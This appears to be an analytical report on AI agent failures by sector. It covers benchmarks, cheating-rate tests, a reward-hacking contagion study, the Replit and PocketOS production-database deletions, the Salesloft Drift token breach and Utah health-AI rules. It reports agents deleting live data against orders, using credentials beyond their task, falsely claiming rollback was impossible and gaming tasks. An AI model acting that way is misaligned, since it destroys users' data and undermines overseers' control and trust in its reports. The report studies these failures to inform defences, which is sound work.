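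Some of the difficulty may come from prohibitions, such as a tool the agent must not call or a record it must not change. Agents succeeded in 66.8% of attempts at tasks with a prohibition and in 82.1% of attempts at other tasks. In 644 of the 876 failed attempts at tasks with a prohibition, though, the agent respected every prohibition but did not do the permitted work correctly. Agents broke or tried to break a prohibition in about 9% of all attempts at these tasks.

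The benchmark also suggests how many failures a deployer might miss. In 650 attempts across the 16 agents, the agent gave the customer an acceptable reply but failed another part of the task. One agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply and the order of its actions passed the checks, and the error showed up only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. A company that reviews only conversations would report fewer failures than one that also checks account records.

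Customer support exists in every sector, and Sinch surveyed only organisations that used or planned to use AI in customer communications. The firms it surveyed may therefore have given their agents fairly similar work, which makes task difficulty a less likely explanation for the gaps Sinch found between sectors.

### Faulty tools and incomplete data

Hu and colleagues also tested nine of their models with deliberate faults in the tools, which is the closest these benchmarks come to testing agents on old systems. Some faults were visible, such as a timeout or a server error. Others were silent, meaning the tool gave no warning when it returned a list with most entries missing, an empty field or an outdated value. By default each task had two faults, and each fault affected two consecutive tool calls.

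Average completion fell from 67.5% without faults to 62.6% with visible errors and 53.4% with silent ones. A visible error prompts the agent to try again, but with a silent one the agent has to notice that the data look wrong. The 14-point drop from silent faults is about as large as the gap between the easiest and hardest industries in the same benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 9 points and Kimi K2.5 lost more than 23, so the choice of model affects how well a deployer copes with bad data. Completion also fell as the number of faults rose. With a mixture of visible and silent faults, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks with one fault and 60.2% with four.

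This strengthens the case that legacy integration raises *p*. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with renamed parameters and changed formats, so an old system's odd conventions may matter less than the partial records it returns without an error. The experiment may understate the problem, because repeating the request always fixed the fault. A patient record with a field nobody filled in stays incomplete however often the agent requests it. But the experiment didn't use a real legacy system, and two faults per task may be more than a well-maintained system produces. The size of the effect in a given sector depends on how often its systems silently return bad data, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

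The simulator is another source of error. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.2, the average score of eight agents fell from 67.9% to 29.3%. In an emergency-department task, for example, the new simulator reported two empty rooms that didn't exist. The agent put a patient in one of them and failed because the task required a different room. With a third simulator, Qwen 3.5 Plus, 24 of the 28 pairs of agents ranked in the same order as with the original. That supports the ranking of the agents but doesn't show that the ranking of industries is equally stable.

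### When sectors use different models

Benchmarks test the same agents on every sector's work, but companies in different sectors don't all buy the same agent. In SQBench's business tasks, the best and worst configurations are 22 points apart, almost three times the gap between industries. In OccuBench, the models' overall scores range from 53% to 80%, about twice the range of the industry averages.

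For unsanctioned actions, the difference between models can be much larger. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI-security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

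OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Suppose two sectors do identical work under identical rules. In the first, 90% of agents run GPT-6.2 Astra and 10% run Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the second, the split is half and half. If the agents behaved as they did in Gray Swan's test, the cheating rates would be:

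- first sector: 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 62.8% ≈ 7%
- second sector: 0.5 × 0.8% + 0.5 × 62.8% ≈ 32%

The second sector would look more than four times as bad only because of the agent it bought. The sector rates from Sinch and Gravitee combine firms regardless of which model they use, so they could hide differences like this.

Gemini 3.8 Flash completed the most tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench (83.6%), and its full run cost about $16, compared with $191 for second-placed Claude Opus 5. It also had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, so a company that chose on success and price would pick the model that cheated most often there. The two results are compatible because Gray Swan's scenarios offer shortcuts that an ordinary refund task may not.

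Sectors might end up using different models. Organisations with sensitive data may prefer open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in the test, so choosing them to protect data would raise the rate of unsanctioned actions. Replacing old models slowly could also raise it, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although those two may also differ in size.

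Differences are smaller in other tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, checked whether models went outside a task's scope or broke an explicit rule during cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives AISI's results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The range may be narrow partly because of the choice of models, since the same two companies took the seven best places in Gray Swan's ranking. But the rates are also higher than most of the two companies' results in that ranking, so a cheating rate measured on one kind of work does not directly predict the rate on another.

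### What the tests leave out

A benchmark usually gives an agent the tools for one task in a fresh, isolated copy of a system, while a deployed agent may keep access to thousands of records it doesn't need. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action only because it lacked the necessary tool. An agent that passed the test for this reason could fail in a company that grants wider permissions.

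Most of the tests also involve a single agent working alone. A human colleague can catch a mistake, which lowers *u*, but other agents can make behaviour worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others. A low cheating rate for an agent tested alone may therefore be a poor predictor of cheating in a sector that runs agents in large teams.

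The sector comparisons also leave out attackers. Gray Swan tests agents' resistance to attacks separately, in public contests. In November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.3% success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The same agent could therefore be compromised far more often at a bank than at a museum if the bank faces many more attempts.

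Finally, nothing real is at stake in these tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the view that small cheats are a warning about more important work. An Anthropic study from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, offers some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. But a success rate gives every failed task the same weight, so in OccuBench a failure at screening job applications lowers an agent's score as much as a failure at ventilating a mine.

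## Software companies: agents that deleted production databases

At two small software businesses, AI agents deleted production databases, the live ones that customers depend on. No attacker was involved, and neither deletion was authorized. Both businesses eventually recovered their data, and their founders described what happened in unusual detail.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit runs a platform where users describe an app in plain language and an agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts.

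SaaStr says that Replit gave each app one database for both testing and live use, and that nobody at SaaStr had realised this. The agent could change that database directly.

Lemkin ordered a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing. He repeated the order many times, including eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. After some database queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

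The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been mistaken. The lack of documentation wouldn't explain the fake data and fake reports that, according to NDTV, Lemkin accused the agent of creating to cover up bugs. Whether the agent lied or was mistaken, a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there.

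Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began giving apps separate test and live databases, with the agent limited to the test database by default. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze. Lemkin had only requested the freeze in the agent's instructions, and nothing in the system locked the code or the database.

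### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment.

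1. The agent ran into a login credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of the Railway account.
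4. It sent Railway one deletion command, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

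The agent's written instructions prohibited guessing and running destructive commands that the user had not requested. The second rule, as the agent quoted it, covers commands in git, a version-control tool, so the deletion violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. This applies mainly to the agent's reasons, since Railway's account confirms the command and the token.

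Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface, which may explain the delay.

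Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, and an old part of Railway's programming interface (API) that deleted data immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it. Railway (2026) has since extended that period to deletions through the API. Leib's article includes no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### The model's error and everyone else's

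In both cases the model made a mistake. A careful programmer would not have run destructive commands during a freeze or deleted a volume without checking what was on it. But people's earlier decisions determined whether the mistake reached live data and whether anyone could undo it.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Deleted a volume unasked and unchecked |
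| Test and live systems | One database for both | Separate test environment, but the token also reached live data |
| Credentials | Direct access to the live database | Full-access token in a file the agent could read |
| Backups | Available, though the agent denied it | In the deleted volume; the customer's other copy was three months old |

The deployer did not make all of these decisions. Replit had designed the single database, which Lemkin didn't know about. The AI Incident Database lists Replit as both developer and deployer in Lemkin's case, and Lemkin as one of those harmed. In the other case, it lists PocketOS as the deployer. Crane had more control than Lemkin, because PocketOS had stored the token where an agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

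Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that the company didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits control where a token works. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the login for third-party apps seems to control what its holder can do, so Crane has a point. The agent's command would have failed if its token could only change domains.

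Railway already knew about the gap in its API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, another customer reported losing a volume through the same command on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway changed the command only after Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views.

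Crane stresses that PocketOS was using a flagship model with explicit safety rules, so switching to a better model was not an option. Security executives in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* call the case a failure of access control. They have reason to say so because they sell access control, just as Crane had reason to blame suppliers and Railway had reason to blame the agent, but they are probably right. A better model would make such errors rarer, while a token with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would limit the damage from an error by any model or employee.

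A fix at one company doesn't protect customers of another. In July 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unlimited permissions, and backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

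### How much freedom programmers give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on how people supervise agents. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or querying a database. Software engineering made up almost half of the calls, and no other field had more than a few percent.

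Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify each call from its context. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

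The 0.8%, about 8,000 calls in this sample, is uncertain because whether an action is irreversible can depend on facts outside the conversation, such as where a hosting company keeps its backups. At PocketOS, the agent was working on a staging task and treated the volume as test data. A classifier given the same context could easily have labeled the deletion harmless.

The sample also overstates software's share of agent work because it counts actions rather than jobs. Suppose a coding job takes 50 tool calls and a refund takes 5. With equal numbers of each, coding would account for 91% of the calls. This may partly explain why software's share is so much larger here than in Microsoft's estimate that software and technology companies run 16% of active agents. The gap may also arise because Anthropic classified the work rather than the employer, so a bank's programmers count under software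 engineering. The data also cover only one company's models, and some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests.

Anthropic studied how people's supervision of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes as they gain experience. By default, users must approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

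Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect which users stay, since heavy users may have preferred it from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. Some users may also have just changed a default setting they disliked.

The interruptions are weak evidence of safe supervision, too. In Anthropic's breakdown, users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because the agent was slow or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. Watching an agent also works only when its mistakes unfold slowly or can be undone. Nobody at PocketOS could have read the deletion command, understood it and stopped it within nine seconds. Anthropic, which sells the agent, argues against rules that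 would require a person to approve every action. Its data support the claim that experienced users stop approving every action, but not the claim that this is equally safe.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the work moved closer to live systems, as the share of sessions spent mainly on operating software (including deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Deleting a volume to fix a login problem is a decision about how to do the work. The study gives no new figure for automatic approval, and it leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of activity and presumably have the least supervision.

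### VentureBeat's survey on human review

Some companies have become more cautious, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), which reports on a monthly survey by the technology site VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy agents either allowed some production changes without human review or were building systems to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. The respondents come from many industries, so the survey measures tolerance for autonomy in software work generally, not only at software companies.

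The 56% combines 32% who already allow such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with 24% who plan to. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. The July survey had 108, according to Renascence, or perhaps 90 with agents if the proportion was similar. With samples this small, the margin of error on the 19-point drop is about 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

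But VentureBeat surveyed different, self-selected readers and panel members each month, and answers to another question suggest that the two groups weren't alike. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past 12 months. Renascence gives 49% for July. The two 12-month periods overlap almost completely, so a real rise of 12 points is unlikely. Either the samples differed or the two figures count different sets of respondents.

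The July figure may also have been unusually high. In June, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), two thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them. The drop from June to August's 56% is about 11 points, within the margin of error. But if the June figure included organisations without agents, the matching August figure would be 47% and the decline would be larger. Three months of data are too few to establish a trend, and Plumb notes that the survey doesn't show why respondents became more cautious.

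### Why software has many public failures and few withdrawals

Technology firms had the lowest rollback rate in Sinch's survey, at 66%, even though some of the best-known agent failures happened in software. These facts conflict less than they seem to, because neither database deletion involved the customer-facing agents that Sinch asked about, and the small gap between technology and other sectors may be chance. There are still good reasons to expect software companies to have both a lower rollback rate and some of the best-known failures.

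Even rare errors happen regularly when agents are used heavily. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, and one in 100,000 of those destroys something valuable, a billion tool calls would produce about 80 such losses. People in software are also well placed to publicise them. Lemkin and Crane each had an online audience and a complaint against a supplier, while the customer who lost a volume on 13 April wrote to a support forum and attracted little notice.

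Most coding errors never get that far, because software is easy to test. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, according to Anthropic. Easy testing makes people more likely to catch a bad action in time (a lower *u*), but only if the code is tested before it is used. The agents at Replit and PocketOS sent commands straight to live systems.

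Code is also easier to restore than a production database. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can often undo a bad change in minutes. A production database changes all the time, and an old copy lacks everything added since it was made, as PocketOS's customers discovered. When a company can easily undo the damage, it has little reason to withdraw the agent. It can narrow the agent's permissions and keep using it. Crane told ABC News after the deletion that he would still use AI every day.

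Software companies also face little regulation specific to their sector. Privacy and contract law apply to them, but they have no regulator like a bank supervisor, who might demand that an agent stay off until someone has explained its behaviour. A low rollback rate may therefore partly reflect companies' freedom to keep using an agent that has failed. None of the surveys can separate the effect of this freedom from the effects of testing and reversal.

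The severity of a software company's failure depends heavily on its customers. PocketOS's clients rented out cars and could rebuild many bookings from payment records. A supplier of hospital software could make the same error, with the same token and missing backup, and leave clinicians without medication records for a weekend. Both might appear under software in incident lists, even though serious harm (*s*) would be far more likely in the second case.

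## Customer service: the Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from hundreds of companies that used the same chat agent. They did this by stealing the access that the companies had granted to the agent. The agent itself made no error, unlike the agents at Replit and PocketOS.

The agent was Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find sales leads. Salesloft, a sales software company, bought Drift in 2024. Companies typically connected Drift to Salesforce, a service where they keep customer records and support requests.

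### Delegated access

A chatbot that updates customer records needs a way into the system that holds them. A company could give the chatbot's supplier an employee's password, but the supplier could then open everything the employee can open. Most companies use a standard called OAuth instead, which lets a user give an outside application access without sharing a password. For Drift and Salesforce, it works roughly like this:

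1. An administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves Drift's request for certain permissions.
2. Salesforce issues a token, a string of characters that represents this approval.
3. Drift stores the token and sends it with each request, and Salesforce accepts it in place of a login.

Drift also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens, so the connection can last for months without anyone logging in again.

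An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, much like a hotel key card, and it gets around login checks because the login has already happened. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances* (2025) describes a related scam in which criminals persuade staff to approve a malicious app. The approval bypasses login codes and password resets, and the app's activity can look trusted because Salesforce issued the token.

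Each company grants access only to its own data, but the supplier ends up holding tokens for all its customers.

### How the attackers got the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud account and took Drift customers' tokens. When Salesloft published these findings in September, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

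Google's threat intelligence team found that the attackers exported Salesforce data from at least 8 to 18 August and exploited no flaw in Salesforce itself (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

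Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let any visitor to its website contact it, and published the fullest account of the breach from a deployer (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days learning how the system was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August from Salesforce and Salesloft.

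Neither human review of the chatbot's replies nor a better model would have helped, because the attackers' requests never went through the chatbot. The weakness was that the token let its holder export every support case at once. A chatbot may need to open a case or look up one customer, but there is no obvious reason for it to export every case.

### What they took and from whom

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that a Google analyst said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both can be true, since 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers. The much larger figure in ITPro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records* comes from the attackers, who had a reason to exaggerate.

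A public list, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, names 31 organisations. Nearly all of them, including Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Workday, sell software, cloud services or security. The mix may be different among the other victims, because the list covers less than 5% of Google's count and security firms are under unusual pressure to tell their customers about a breach.

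Most of the stolen data consisted of business contact details and the text of support requests. The attackers searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare searched the same data and found 104 of its own access tokens. It found no sign of misuse but replaced them anyway. Cloudflare had never asked customers to send passwords or keys, but some had pasted them into support requests, which shows that a company can hold data much more sensitive than it intended to collect.

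The damage depended on what data Drift could access at each company. Dynatrace, a software company that doesn't store support cases in Salesforce, lost only business contact details. Elastic's Salesforce data was untouched, but the attackers may have read one mailbox, where a few messages contained credentials that might still have worked. In late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its investigations at the time. That was only days after the theft, so it is weak evidence about later misuse.

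### Vercel and Context.ai

An April 2026 breach at Vercel, which hosts web applications and sells tools for building them, also began with stolen tokens but spread differently. According to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026), Context.ai uses AI to automate business tasks. Its office product let users authorise agents to act in their other applications.

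Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware that infected Context.ai around February 2026. Context.ai says in its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) that it stopped an intruder in its cloud account in March and informed one affected customer. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the breach at Context.ai to take over a Vercel employee's Google work account, then reached the employee's Vercel account and the company's internal systems. The attacker then read customers' environment variables, the settings an application needs to run, which often include passwords and keys. Vercel calls the stolen variables "non-sensitive", meaning only that customers had not marked them as sensitive, and it told customers to replace any keys they contained. Vercel has not said how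 many customers were affected. It first reported a "limited subset" and later a small number of additional accounts.

In both cases the attackers broke into a supplier, stole access that users had granted to an AI tool, and looked for credentials to other systems. Neither company reports that a model misbehaved.

The main difference is who granted the access. Companies had chosen Drift and connected it to their own records. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when asked for permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this, which Vercel doesn't address in its bulletin. Each company has an interest in stressing the other's part, but their accounts are compatible. A security team that reviewed only the tools Vercel had bought would have missed Context.ai.

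The Vercel attack also took more steps. A Drift token gave direct access to customer records, while Vercel's attacker had to get through an employee's account and several internal systems. Vercel could have stopped the attack at any of those points. But Vercel is a supplier, so one employee's choice exposed other companies' secrets.

### Why customer-service agents are exposed

Customer-service agents have to read messages from strangers, including any attacker who hides instructions in a complaint. Hidden instructions played no part in the Drift breach, but they give attackers a second way to compromise the same kind of agent. An internal agent that reads only documents written by staff is harder to attack this way.

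These agents also need access to customer records, for example to tell a customer where an order is. Many companies buy the agent from a supplier instead of building it, and the supplier stores access tokens for all of them. According to a Google analyst quoted by CyberScoop, one token stolen from Salesloft let the attackers obtain tokens for any organisation linked to Drift.

When many companies share a supplier, their failures can happen all at once, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 700 companies each build their own chatbot, and each has a 1% chance of a breach in any year. On average there will be seven breaches a year, and a year with none will be very rare. If all 700 buy from one supplier with the same 1% chance, the average is still seven, but on average 99 years in 100 will have no breaches and one will have 700. A specialist supplier may well have better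 security than most of its customers, which would lower the average, but a breach would still affect all 700 companies. This also matters for where the first serious harm is likely to occur.

### One breach in many sectors

Shared suppliers make it hard to rank sectors, because a sector's failure rate can jump when a supplier it relies on has a breach. Take two sectors in which 10% of companies have an agent incident of their own each year. In the first, 30% of companies use the same chatbot, and in the second, 10% do. If attackers breach the chatbot's supplier and reach all its customers, the shares with at least one incident become:

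- first sector: 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 37%
- second sector: 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 19%

The first sector now looks about twice as bad, although its companies are no worse at running agents. The next year, both sectors may be back at 10%. A survey's margin of error doesn't account for this year-to-year variation.

The Drift breach may have raised the number of failures reported in two surveys, because each affected company could report it separately. Gravitee asked in December 2025 about incidents in the past year, so a company that lost data through Drift could have answered yes. Sinch asked a month later whether companies had ever shut down an agent over a governance failure, and some may have counted disconnecting Drift. An incident list that records the whole campaign as one event would understate how many companies were affected.

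It can also be unclear which sector a breach belongs to. If a bank pastes a password into a support request to its software supplier, and attackers steal it from there, the breach is at the supplier but the bank bears much of the risk. In late 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes customer-management software. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* then warned US brokerage firms that they could be exposed through a vendor that used Gainsight, even if they didn't use it themselves. The American Hospital Association also passed the FBI's alert on to hospitals, though that doesn't show that any hospital lost data.

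The Gainsight case also raises the question of whether these breaches belong in statistics about AI agents. In June 2026, attackers took tokens from Klue, a supplier of sales intelligence, and used them to copy Salesforce data, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* on that breach. The method was much the same as with Drift, and it would have worked whether or not the supplier's product used AI. A list of agent failures that includes Drift but omits Gainsight and Klue sorts breaches by type of product rather than by what went wrong. Still, agents may make such breaches more common, because agents are useful only when companies connect them to other systems.

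### Defences after the breach

Google said the attacks stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, but by then the attackers had been exporting data for more than a week. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, replaced its credentials, limited staff privileges and improved its logs. Mandiant checked the repairs and found no continuing intrusion. In March 2026, Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift in favour of agents from another company, 1mind, which still leaves customers dependent on a shared supplier.

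Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from its Salesforce system, reconnected them with new credentials and began replacing those credentials weekly. Weekly replacement gives attackers less time to use stolen credentials but may not prevent a theft. The attackers exported Cloudflare's data about four and a half days after their first login, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the two. Attackers who expected the replacement could have exported the data on the first day. They could also have stolen the new credentials if they still had access to Drift's cloud account.

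The best evidence for any defence comes from Okta, which sells login and access-control software and also used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attackers tried a stolen token on the company's Salesforce system but failed because Salesforce accepted Drift's token only from approved network addresses. This is a more useful test than a drill because the same attack succeeded elsewhere. Okta had begun requiring such controls in late 2023, according to its *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), and it also escaped the Gainsight breach.

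This is Okta's account of its own success, and the company benefits commercially from it. Many software suppliers don't offer the restriction, and an attacker who controls the supplier's servers might be able to send requests from an approved address. Okta also recommends binding each token to the program that requested it, using a secret key that the program holds, so that a thief would need both the token and the key.

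Other measures have less evidence behind them. Microsoft has added near-real-time monitoring of connected applications, according to SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026). To prevent a theft like Cloudflare's, such a system would have to alert staff during the days of exploration or cut off access within three minutes of the export starting. Vercel introduced safer defaults for environment variables. All the stolen variables it describes were ones customers had not marked as sensitive, which suggests that the marking gave some protection.

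These defences were still incomplete at the time of the Klue breach, ten months after Drift. HackerOne, Tanium and BeyondTrust, which all sell security products or services, were among the victims of both breaches. They may have lost less the second time, and nobody has published which controls they had added. But disconnecting Drift could not protect them if attackers stole a token they had granted to another vendor.

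## Hospitals and health insurers: sensitive records and human approval

A health agent can expose a patient's records or contribute to a wrong decision about the patient's care. The surveys rank healthcare above finance, with 92.7% of healthcare firms reporting a confirmed or suspected incident and 75% reporting a rollback. These surveys mainly concern privacy, security and governance. They don't measure clinical error, which is harder to count, partly because a clinician usually has to approve what the software proposes.

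### What health agents may do without a clinician

Most health AI only produces drafts or suggestions. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, lists the uses that already help clinicians and patients: writing notes from a recorded visit, answering clinical questions from published evidence, giving patients information, and drafting paperwork and billing codes. Other agents book appointments, sort patients by urgency, or prepare requests for an insurer's approval.

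A draft law that Utah published on 24 November 2026 would sort clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes:

- **assistive:** the system drafts a note or suggests a diagnosis, and a licensed clinician decides whether to act on it
- **directive:** the system carries out a clinical action before a clinician reviews it, following an approved written protocol
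- **integrated autonomous:** the system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review

Only assistive systems could operate freely. The other two classes would need a temporary agreement with the state. An agent that sorts patients by urgency might belong to any of the three, depending on whether a nurse confirms its choice before the patient hears it.

For insurers, the main legal distinction is between approving and refusing treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, allows insurers to use AI on requests for treatment but requires a physician or another qualified clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds. This makes sense because wrongly refusing a scan can delay a diagnosis, while wrongly approving one costs the insurer money. The insurer's safety record therefore depends on how carefully a clinician reads each proposed refusal.

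Utah is moving towards more autonomy for health AI. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) says the new projects include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) lists two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among the organisations that signed contracts to test tools and report back.

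### Utah's prescription agent

The best-documented case is Doctronic, a company whose AI began handling prescription renewals in Utah in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state legislature created the AI policy office in 2024 and let it waive specific rules for companies that test AI under supervision.

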